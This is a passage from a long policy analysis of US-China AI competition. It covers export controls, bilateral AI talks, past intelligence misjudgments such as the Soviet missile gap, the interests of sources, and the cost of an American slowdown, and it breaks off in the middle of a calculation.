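In a security dilemma, the steps one country takes for its own safety look threatening to another. The second country can't be sure the first is only protecting itself, so it takes steps of its own, which alarm the first. Both can end up less safe even if neither meant to attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai described AI competition in these terms during President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, she thinks the harder each side seeks security through a technological lead, the more insecurity both may create, unless they agree on some guardrails.

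The dilemma may be worse for AI than for missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can't count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Each side can therefore more easily assume the worst. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University worries that one side could mistake a malfunction in the other's AI for a deliberate attack.

American restraint helps only if Chinese leaders would rather be safe than ahead. It reassures them in the stag hunt described earlier, but in the prisoner's dilemma they take advantage of it. Anyone who calls the AI contest a security dilemma is therefore assuming that China prefers safety. One way to test this assumption is to compare what Chinese officials and companies did after American moves with what each model would have predicted. The black-box predictions here assume that China is racing to AGI.

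| American move | Black-box prediction | Differentiated prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting chips | China takes every foreign chip it can still get, retaliates, and keeps its best models secret | Companies want Nvidia chips and officials want Chinese ones; developers short of chips economise and publish their models |
| Declaring a race for dominance | Beijing starts its own race to AGI | Ministries carry on with their plans, and diplomats use the declaration to win over other countries |
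| Offering talks | China refuses, or talks only to gain time | Diplomats and scholars welcome talks on shared dangers, but nobody offers to slow Chinese companies down |

The differentiated model looks more accurate in hindsight than it is, because an analyst with half a dozen actors to choose from can nearly always find one whose behaviour fits. A good fit is therefore evidence for the model only where the model would have ruled out some other outcome.

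### Chip restrictions

The black-box model made its worst predictions about the chips that Washington still allowed China to buy. Beijing left hundreds of thousands of H200s waiting in Hong Kong. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he had seen "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" as they tried to build their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). "The Chinese" here covers both the companies that wanted the chips and the officials who withheld approval. A black-box model that gave China the single goal of self-reliance would have predicted that officials would block the imports, but not that companies would want to buy them.

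Chinese developers also adapted to having fewer chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the first American limits. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that after the October 2022 controls, Chinese researchers focused relatively more on compressing models and on more efficient ways of adapting and running them.

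The same researchers counted forks, which are copies of a public code repository that programmers make so they can change it. Around major American policy events, language-model repositories associated with China each gained an average of 0.143 extra forks a week, or about one every seven weeks. American repositories each gained 0.012 a week, or about one every year and a half. The difference was largest around the chip controls.

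This evidence is suggestive, but other events could also explain it. OpenAI released ChatGPT nearly two months after the October 2022 chip controls and never offered it officially in China, which gave Chinese programmers a separate reason to work on open models. Jin and colleagues claim only an association, and they note that both governments favoured open-source AI before the controls.

The black-box model does not easily explain why Chinese companies release their models openly. Alibaba published more than 100 open-weight AI models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, and Z.ai and Moonshot became more open over time. A government that expected the first country to reach AGI to dominate the world would be very unlikely to let its companies give Americans their best work. But publishing makes commercial sense for a company short of chips, because customers can run the model on their own machines.

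The black-box model did better on retaliation. It treats China as a single player that retaliates against each American move, so it would have predicted something like the licences Beijing began to require in 2025 for exports of certain rare earths and the magnets made from them. When former officials and experts from both countries met in Beijing that October, the Chinese participants described the licences as a reciprocal answer to American limits on chips and chipmaking machines. Their joint statement, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), also records that the Chinese side admitted the measures could reduce China's market share. The Trump administration had also raised tariffs that year, so the chip rules were probably not the only cause.

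Chinese retaliation against American moves is not entirely automatic. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in overseas data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The day after that, Xi Jinping welcomed Trump in person at Shenzhen's airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Chinese leaders may have planned this mixture of threat and charm, but an analyst who expected one fixed reaction would have predicted only part of it.

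### Did the controls cause the push for self-reliance?

Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing was going to pursue self-reliance anyway. They are right about the goal, since technological self-reliance was already a national priority in the Five-Year Plans for 2016 to 2020 and 2021 to 2025, before the broad chip controls of October 2022.

Their argument is weaker on how hard Chinese companies tried. While Nvidia's chips were better and easy to buy, an AI company had little reason to put up with Huawei's. The controls made supply uncertain, so using Chinese chips, as officials had wanted for years, became a sensible precaution for companies too. The participants in the Beijing meeting similarly agreed that the restrictions had at first hindered Chinese AI, and that leading companies had then sped up their research, raised money and used increasingly capable Chinese chips. The Chinese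 delegation included the executive secretary of the country's semiconductor association, who had an interest in that account, but the American delegation endorsed it too.

The controls therefore probably sped up an existing policy. Nobody can say by how much, because it's impossible to observe what China would have done if it had kept its access to Nvidia's chips. The effect could be large for chips and still small for AI as a whole, since Huawei's output remains a few percent of Nvidia's.

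### Talk of dominance

The Trump administration declared a race and called for American technological dominance in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Days later, the Chinese government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. According to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), the Chinese plan covers technology transfer, help for other countries to build capacity, cross-border open-source work and common standards for computing power.

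Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* contrasts American talk of dominance with Chinese support for multilateralism, but finds that the strategies themselves are converging. Both, for instance, try to speed up AI adoption at home. China's plan came too soon after the American one to be much of a reply, since officials must have drafted most of it earlier. But its offer of technology and a say in decisions was well suited to governments that dislike the idea of American dominance.

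The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 is a slightly better test, because Chinese officials had a few weeks to adjust it after the American plan. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* notes that, unlike the American plan, it doesn't mention defence or the military, and that its main aim is to transform China's economy and society. The Chinese armed forces surely have their own AI plans, but the civilian leadership did not publicly respond by declaring a race. Luna Sun, in *China’s quest for AI self-reliance undeterred by Trump’s new action plan*, described Beijing as carrying on much as before, and reported an estimate that Chinese firms would hold 55 percent of their home market by 2027. The differentiated model predicted this response better, but largely because it predicted little change.

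American talk of dominance could also weaken the people in China who want safety rules, because their opponents can argue that rules would only help the Americans win. A month before the Action Plan, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that China's new AI safety association would find it hard to work with Americans. It blamed the Trump administration's emphasis on opportunity over safety and hawkish attitudes in both countries.

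Chinese safety advocates' later actions show little sign of this effect. Three months after the Action Plan, the Chinese participants at the Beijing meeting joined the Americans in asking for a high-level dialogue on loss of control. They also wanted the two governments to agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres. Chinese research on AI safety kept growing, and by November 2026 *Qiushi* was warning about human survival. But advocates may have lost arguments inside ministries without outsiders hearing about it, and they might have achieved more if Washington had talked differently.

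Chinese analysts also have trouble working out who speaks for the United States. An analysis from Fudan University describes the signals around the May 2026 summit. While the presidents were meeting, Anthropic warned in a report that Chinese laboratories could cut the American lead to a few months by exploiting loopholes in export controls. Afterwards, Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged that Trump had said China could buy certain chips, but added that it would be "dumb" to sell technology that China could copy and use to leap ahead. Someone in Beijing who treats America as a black box could read all of this as one plan to keep China down. Rendall and colleagues see the H200 sales as a sign that Washington has not raced consistently either.

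### Talks since 2024

The US and Chinese governments held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American "restrictions and pressure" (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*). That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Formal talks on AI risks then stopped until 2026.

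Trump and Xi restarted talks between their governments on AI in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry confirmed that they had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the dialogue to keep powerful models away from groups such as hackers and terrorists. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off" and wanted a broader agenda.

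The presidents met again in Washington in September. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* describes a White House fact sheet announcing a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular exchange on risks and benefits, with another round likely in November. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead* reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer admitted that most governments have no AI department to call. A commentary in China-US Focus had earlier questioned the value of an AI hotline because the two countries' existing crisis channels had a poor record.

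After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent announced that they had agreed AI should never take major military action on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The Chinese account, from Xinhua, is vaguer. As quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), it reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", but does not refer to military decisions.

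An analyst who expected China to refuse talks would have been wrong, but one who expected it to use them to gain time could still be right. The differentiated model better predicted the topics, which Chinese scholars had been proposing for months. Both models correctly implied that Beijing would not volunteer to slow its companies down.

The most important prediction, made by race advocates, is that China would keep developing AI if the United States stopped. It remains untested because Washington offered talks but no slowdown between 2022 and 2026. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. ABP Live observes that he and Xi had both resisted calls from parts of the American technology industry to slow development.

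### How much a Chinese offer reveals

Trump gave the standard reply to Chinese proposals at the September summit. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), he rejected brakes on AI and said that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind. That claim is hard to reconcile with his post before the summit that China, like him, wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

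Simple arithmetic supports the core of the reply. Suppose winning the race is worth 1, a truce is worth 0 and losing is worth −L. A country with a chance q of winning can expect q − (1 − q)L from racing, so it prefers a truce whenever L is greater than q/(1 − q).

| Chance of winning | How bad losing must be, compared with how good winning is, for a truce to be better |
|---|---|
| 25% | more than a third as bad |
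| 50% | more than equally bad |
| 75% | more than three times as bad |

If China has a one-in-four chance of winning the race, it should want a truce even if losing would hurt it much less than winning would help it. An offer of a truce would therefore reveal little about how China would behave once it was ahead. The same offer would reveal more if China had drawn level with the United States. This calculation leaves out the risk of losing control of the AI, which would make a truce more attractive to both sides.

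Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, apply similar reasoning to the United States. They imagine a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent at the starting line, may as well run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race. Goldstein and Salib thought DeepSeek's success strengthened the case for a truce, while many Americans saw it as a reason to race harder. They accept that an AI lead might compound, making each further step more valuable to the country ahead, but argue that when the two sides are nearly tied, extra investment gains little because the rival can match it.

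These arguments together imply that Beijing is most likely to offer a truce when it is behind, which is when Americans have the least reason to accept one.

Chinese officials have so far given up very little in these talks. In Geneva they protested about chip limits, but in September 2026 they agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel even though, as Greer said, advanced chips weren't part of the negotiations. Accepting inspections of Chinese laboratories or limits on what Chinese companies may train would be a much larger concession. Cai thinks China would refuse to be "folded passively" into safety reviews that Americans had designed alone.

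Beijing doesn't sign every international pledge, even when it would have to do little to comply. The Next Web reported that neither China nor the United States signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France, Canada, four other countries and ten companies signed on November 9, 2026. The call set no deadlines or common limits on risk, so signing would have committed China to almost nothing. Chinese officials may have stayed away because they prefer to work through the United Nations. Cai argues that AI governance must include developing countries and must not become a club of a few technological powers.

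On the cynical view, China is interested in safety only because it is behind, so its interest should fade as the gap closes. In July 2026, when Kimi K3 seemed to have nearly caught up, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, and two months later he agreed to the incident channel. This counts slightly against the cynical view. But the gap seemed that small for only a few months, and American companies had moved ahead again by November.

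### Does race talk fulfil itself?

Paul Triolo says in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the idea of an AGI arms race has become a self-fulfilling prophecy, driven by each side's fear that the other will gain a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks this fear could lead to war, because Chinese leaders who otherwise wouldn't move against Taiwan might do so if they believed that American companies were close to AGI and were using chips made there.

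Talk of an AI race can make China race only if Chinese officials hear it, believe it and move money or chips because of it. Triolo himself thought in 2025 that officials in Beijing knew about the idea of a decisive advantage but probably hadn't thought through its implications. Amadori and colleagues quote a similar argument, that the story of a race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still is one, because almost nobody outside the West promotes it. Critics who accept this can't also say that race talk has already made China race, though they can still warn that it may do so one day.

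China moved somewhat in the predicted direction in 2026. Its Five-Year Plan included the goal of exploring paths to AGI, and ByteDance greatly increased its spending. But over the previous two years, American talk of a race had grown quickly and AI had advanced quickly too, and Chinese officials would have noticed the technology even if American politicians had said nothing.

The reasons people in China give can help separate these causes. When Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed the dangers of AI in September 2026, he named Claude and GPT as systems that make it easier to find and exploit security flaws, according to ABC News. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential Beijing think tank, pointed to Anthropic's Mythos. In the statement from the October 2025 meeting, the Chinese participants linked the rare-earth licences to chip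 restrictions. The statement also lists the Action Plan's call for dominance among the year's events, but does not link any Chinese measure to it.

On this evidence, what Americans build and what they refuse to sell affect Chinese behaviour more than what they say. The effect of talk could be larger than it looks, because Chinese officials might not admit that a speech frightened them. The claim that American expectations are self-fulfilling is most convincing for chips. Washington restricted sales partly because it expected China to become a technological rival. The restrictions then strengthened the Chinese officials who wanted to do without American chips, and Americans can now cite China's blocking of H200s as proof that it always intended to do without them.

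A publicly funded American project to build AGI, like the one the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in 2024, would put China's leaders under much more pressure than any speech, because generals who wanted a crash programme could point to the project's budget and data centres. China's mild response to the Action Plan is a poor guide to how the leaders would answer those generals.

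## Checking the picture against past errors and interested sources

Nobody will know how China's generals would respond to an American AGI project unless the United States starts one. But Americans have been assessing secretive rivals for decades, and some of their forecasts are old enough to check. They have badly overestimated rivals in some cases and badly underestimated them in others.

### The missile gap

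In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies forecast how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union would have. Howard Stoertz, a Soviet specialist who had worked on the forecasts, reviewed the record in 1968, and his review is part of the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970).

| Estimate | Soviet ICBM force | Date it referred to |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles | mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
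| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers | mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers | September 1961 |
| Later count | 4 missiles | 1961 |

The true number turned out to be far below the bottom of the 1960 range, even though the range looks cautious. According to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, every member of the board that approved it thought a force of more than 200 was unlikely.

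*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of how Air Force analysts came to predict that the Soviets would have about 500 long-range bombers. The analysts assumed that Moscow wanted to be able to destroy a long list of American bases and cities, which American studies suggested would take about 500 bombers. They then estimated the floor space of the bomber factory in Moscow, assumed that it ran two shifts and would grow more efficient, added a second factory that nobody had seen, and arrived at roughly the same number.

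CIA economists noticed that the numbers on Soviet bombers' tails ended in 10 to 14 or 20 to 24, but never in 15 to 19. This meant the factory was making bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The bomber forecast collapsed, but the Soviet Union had just launched Sputnik, so analysts could suppose it had switched to missiles. Kaplan writes that Air Force intelligence essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". Hardly anyone then asked whether the Soviet leaders had the goal that both forecasts assumed.

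Analysts also disagreed about how to interpret missing evidence. By August 1958, the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the missile maker Convair, knew that his company needed at least 20 tests before it could call a missile ready. He thought that if the Soviet Union was about to deploy 100 missiles, it must have carried out many more than six tests, and the CIA had missed some. The CIA slowly concluded instead that the forecast of 100 missiles was wrong.

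Stoertz attributes the error partly to the analysts' rule that a lack of firm evidence of deployed missiles did not mean there were none. The rule was reasonable while Americans could see very little of the Soviet Union. It became less reasonable after August 1960, when the first fully successful spy satellite brought back more usable photographs than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane. By September 1961, American intelligence had good coverage of more than half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be, and had found only a few sites.

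The analysts had judged the Soviet missile itself fairly well but were wrong about how many the Soviet leaders would order. Those leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their first, cumbersome ICBMs and wait for a smaller model, so they did not have the large ICBM force that Americans feared most. The Soviet Union was still dangerous. It had meanwhile deployed 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

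Even then, the head of Air Force intelligence insisted that the Soviet Union had about 50 ICBM launchers. One of his four reasons was its aggressive foreign policy, which he took as a sign of a substantial missile force, but Khrushchev was bluffing.

### Overestimates of China

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports both this and one official's later conclusion that Altman was using the claim as a "sales pitch". No such project has come to light in the nine years since. The Chinese government's AI megaproject at the time was small and scattered, as described earlier.

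Other early warnings were based on China's data and state support. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The argument was plausible for facial recognition, since a government with widespread cameras and few privacy rules can collect many faces. But language models turned out to matter most. Developers train them largely on text from the internet, which American companies could also collect. The scarce input for these models was chips.

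People still make the argument from data. In August 2025, Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development* again cited experts who thought central control and looser privacy rules gave Chinese developers an edge. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that China could overtake the United States by 2031. That could still happen, but more than halfway to that date, Chinese models were behind.

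### DeepSeek R1 and the opposite mistake

By the end of 2024, many Americans had become too confident. Goldstein and Salib recall that four American companies seemed to be at the frontier and no Chinese company seemed able to match them. Graylin mentions earlier estimates that China was 12 to 14 months behind.

Critics of the race argument encouraged this confidence. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviewed major policy documents and 62 academic publications that had appeared by 2024. Several critics thought others had exaggerated China's abilities. They pointed out that Chinese technology companies had about 15 percent of the market value of American ones, that the United States had produced 61 notable AI models to China's 15, and that an index of governments' readiness for AI ranked China 23rd. These figures may be correct, but none measures how good the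 best Chinese model was.

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, on January 20, 2025. It showed that a Chinese laboratory could roughly match OpenAI's o1 within months, using chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. This was strong evidence against an American lead of more than a year.

R1 matched OpenAI's second-best model, o1. OpenAI had already announced o3, which was considerably better, so R1 was not evidence that China and the United States were level. Amodei argued at the time that R1 was about what to expect from normal progress by a country catching up.

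The claim that R1 cost only $6 million caused much of the alarm. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it made R1. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.79 million chip-hours of V3's final training by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.6 million. DeepSeek wrote that this total leaves out its earlier experiments, which Gregory Allen mentioned to Congress. It also leaves out salaries, the price of buying the chips and the further training that turned V3 into R1. Many people compared the figure with the billions of dollars that American companies were spending on everything, when a fair comparison would have been with the final training run of one American model.

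Opinion then swung the other way. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call", and its app topped Apple's download chart. By August, David Sacks was saying the United States had been perhaps three to six months ahead in AI models since DeepSeek's launch. That estimate was reasonable, though a little below Epoch AI's long-run average. Others went further and spoke of parity.

The benchmark results people quoted made the change look larger than it was. According to Fox Business, the American lead on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. On MMMU, a harder test that includes pictures, the lead fell only from 13.5 points to 8.1. By then, leading models were close to the maximum score on MMLU. Allen compared the problem to college entrance exams, which partly measure how well students have prepared for them.

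Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, makes a similar mistake when arguing against racing. He cites a fall in the performance gap from nine to two percent in 13 months as proof that technological leads vanish quickly. A small difference in scores can still hide several months of progress, as the government tests of DeepSeek V4 later showed.

Graylin put the gap at two to three months in 2026, and in July some commentators concluded that Kimi K3 had closed it. The gap widens or narrows with each major release, but people's opinions of Chinese AI have probably changed more than the gap has.

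### Scoring "AI 2027"

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the next few years. In the story, American developers press on because they believe they would otherwise lose catastrophically to China. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* treats the scenario as science fiction and describes its two endings, one in which safety rules lead to a benevolent AGI and another in which AI systems escape human control and spread across the galaxy.

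The scenario includes several specific forecasts about China for the middle of 2026.

| Forecast for mid-2026 | What had happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute | About 14 percent early in the year, and probably less later | About right |
| Chinese-made chips are about three years behind | Three to four years, by Epoch AI's estimate | About right |
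| The best Chinese company is about six months behind | Three to seven months | About right |
| China's leader commits fully to AI and starts to nationalise research | AI became a top priority, but companies still compete and publish their models | Wrong so far |
| One group controls nearly half of China's AI compute, and most new chips go to a single site at a nuclear power plant | No public evidence | Wrong so far |

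Kokotajlo and his co-authors predicted China's capabilities well but its leaders' decisions badly. Americans' guesses about Soviet missiles followed the same pattern.

*AI 2027* models some of China's internal decision-making. Its Chinese leader distrusts software companies and prefers factories, until hawks in the Party persuade him to change course. His initial views fairly described Chinese policy before 2026, but the change did not happen when the scenario predicted.

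A scenario describes only one possible path, and a push that came a year late would still support much of its reasoning. In the scenario, Chinese spies also steal the weights of the leading American model in early 2027, which nobody can check yet.

### Who gains from which picture

During the missile gap, the highest estimates came from the Air Force, which stood to get more missiles and a larger share of the defence budget if people believed them. Rendall and colleagues compare the AI industry's lobbying to cases like this, in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest exaggerated a foreign threat.

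The Transformer article is the most detailed history of this lobbying. It draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. They trace how technology companies have used the race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. They think some people who tell this story sincerely believe it, while others want contracts, looser rules or returns on their investments.

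American laboratories and investors have invoked China most often to argue against regulation. In 2024, California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025, a group funded by Meta ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China win. In its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including a request for looser copyright rules.

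These appeals seem to work. Responsible Statecraft reports that, according to the investor Marc Andreessen, some officials in Washington favoured regulation until he brought up China, and then they said American companies needed to succeed. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said was necessary to win the race, but it did not become law.

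Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". It holds only if a lead gained by dropping rules would last, rules slow companies down, and the extra speed makes the country safer overall. He rejects all three assumptions. He works at Peking University's law school in Shenzhen, which someone determined to dismiss him could also call an interest.

Defence contractors have a simpler, financial motive. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp of Palantir said that either America or its adversaries would own the technology. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI received a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

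Nvidia's interest is different, because it wants to sell chips to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that America wins if every AI developer in the world builds on American technology. He benefits if people believe that Chinese companies will soon have good chips of their own, since an export ban would then achieve little and cost Nvidia its sales.

Supporters of export controls have interests as well. Anthropic argues in *2028* (2026) that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments. Tighter controls would also weaken Chinese companies that sell cheaper models than Anthropic does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who called for a trillion-dollar build-out of data centres and power, soon afterwards started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres. The fund reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

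Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded several of the institutes that shaped the controls, including RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It also supported fellowships that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

The same foundation is Transformer's main funder and pays for the centre that employs the article's author, as the article discloses. Its money therefore supports institutes that helped build the case for controls as well as journalists who criticise the race story behind those controls. This makes it hard to argue that the funder dictated the article's conclusion. But the foundation worries about catastrophic risks from AI, and an article blaming the industry for a false race suits people who want more regulation.

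Chinese companies can also gain from either picture. A start-up looking for capital or customers wants to seem as advanced as American laboratories, which is one reason to check the benchmarks it chooses. A company that depends on foreign chips or cloud services may prefer to look like a harmless seller of useful software.

Chinese state media have to serve two audiences. At home they can celebrate each success as proof that China is catching up. Abroad, as He and Heeks describe, Beijing dismisses talk of a new cold war as a smear by "some political forces" in the United States and accuses Washington of a "cold war mentality" when it restricts technology. Portraying China as a peaceful country that only wants AI for its factories would help Beijing argue against export controls.

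None of these motives makes a claim false. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had reason to prefer a low count of Soviet missiles. In 1960 they expected the Soviets to have about 50 ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Air Force expected about 200. Their figure was still more than ten times too high, but it was much closer than the Air Force's. The CIA had less to gain from a high count but also overestimated the Soviet force, so self-interest can't explain the whole mistake.

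A reader needs other evidence when a source has a motive for making a claim. Anthropic has an interest in accusing Chinese companies of distillation, but papers by Chinese researchers confirm that some of it happens. A statement is also stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest. Huang's admission that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China was better evidence than his earlier denials.

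### Warning signs

A reader should be more careful with a claim about Chinese AI when:

- The analyst assumes a goal, works out what China would need to reach it, and reports the result as an estimate of what China has. The figure of 500 Soviet bombers came about this way.
- Years of searching without finding anything have not changed the estimate, and nobody has explained what a search should have found.
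- Several estimates differ but all depend on the same untested assumption.
- A measurement of chips or models turns into a prediction about what Chinese leaders will order, with no evidence about the leaders.
- One cheap training run, or one test that most models nearly pass, stands for the whole country.
- A single new model has moved someone from "far behind" to "level", or back again.
- The speaker would recommend the same policy whether China was ahead, level or behind.
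- The only evidence comes from someone who would gain if others believed it.

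## What each picture implies for an American slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on companies and governments to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed with his concerns. President Trump responded the next day by talking about China. According to NDTV's *Trump Rejects Calls To Slow AI Development Amid Race With China*, he worried about giving up America's edge and thought winning would itself help with the risks. KIOS's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium and said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China".

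People use "slowing down" for at least four kinds of proposal. Johnson raised the same objection to a moratorium and to regulation, though the two would cause delays of very different lengths.

| Proposal | What Americans would do | What it would cost them against China |
|---|---|---|
| Light safety rules | Publish safety policies, test models for dangerous abilities and report the results | Probably days |
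| Spending part of the lead | Slow all the leading laboratories for a limited time and work on safety | Weeks or months, depending on the plan |
| Unilateral pause | Stop advancing the frontier, whatever China does | In the end, the whole lead |
| Verified joint pause | Stop together with China, with each country checking the other | Little, unless China cheats |

### What light rules cost

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimated the cost of the rules under discussion in 2025, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These rules require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties, and tell the government about any that could.

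Alexander guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already run such tests, spend $5 million and $15 million a year, and he allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work. Training GPT-6, then still to come, would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add a thousandth at most. People at AI laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested about 1 percent of training costs. He added another 1 percent for likely later demands, such as outside audits and location checks on chips.

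He thought the United States had ten times as much compute as China, and that this gave it a lead of one to two years. If the rules raised costs by 2 percent, the tenfold advantage would fall to about 9.8, which on his figures would shorten the lead by three to six days. The measured lead has been shorter than he assumed, but the rules would still take away less than 1 percent of any lead that came from a tenfold advantage in compute (log 1.02 / log 10 = 0.0086).

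Alexander also considers that he might be wrong by a factor of ten and that several such costs might add up. Ten rules that each raised costs by 10 percent would together multiply costs by 2.6 and use up about 41 percent of the lead. He accepts that costs on that scale could change the outcome of a close race.

His estimate relies on an informal survey of laboratory staff, and it measures the burden of testing in money, though that burden may mostly be delay. A cheap test can still hold up a model for a month, so the power to block models could matter more than the price of testing them.

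Anthropic's draft bill would make it hard for the government to block a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and a federal judge would have to order the suspension. One legal expert called the bill reasonable but weaker than a competing one in the House.

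In June 2026, without such a law, the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Even if Anthropic had also stopped all its research, Chinese developers would have gained at most three weeks on that one company.

Abiri doubts that good rules slow companies down at all. He writes that environmental standards did not kill the car industry and credits them with creating Tesla and BYD. He also cites a review which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. But car makers compete over decades, so this is weak evidence about AI laboratories that are months apart. His claim that AI capabilities spread quickly is more relevant, because if Chinese developers take much of their progress from American models, a rule that slows American progress also slows China's.

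An analyst who thinks Chinese officials mainly want AI to be widely used should worry more about rules for AI's users than about safety tests at a few very rich laboratories, which would barely affect adoption. Alexander's example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to check every year for discrimination and to offer people an appeal. He thinks such rules could discourage thousands of small users from adopting AI, and that adoption is where China is most likely to win.

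Some safety rules might even lengthen the American lead. SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, and a Chinese company that stole those weights could close the whole gap at once.

### How long a lead would last

A real slowdown would use up the lead month by month. The calculation below is an illustration with round numbers.

Let L be the American lead in months. Suppose that both countries at first advance at the same pace, making one month of progress each month. The Americans then slow to a fraction a of their old pace, where 1 means no change and 0 means a complete stop. Let c be the dependent share, the part of Chinese progress that depends on the American frontier. That part slows along with the Americans while the rest continues, so the Chinese pace becomes (1 − c) + ca. Each month the lead shrinks by the difference between the two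 paces:

(1 − c) + ca − a = (1 − c)(1 − a)

China therefore catches up after

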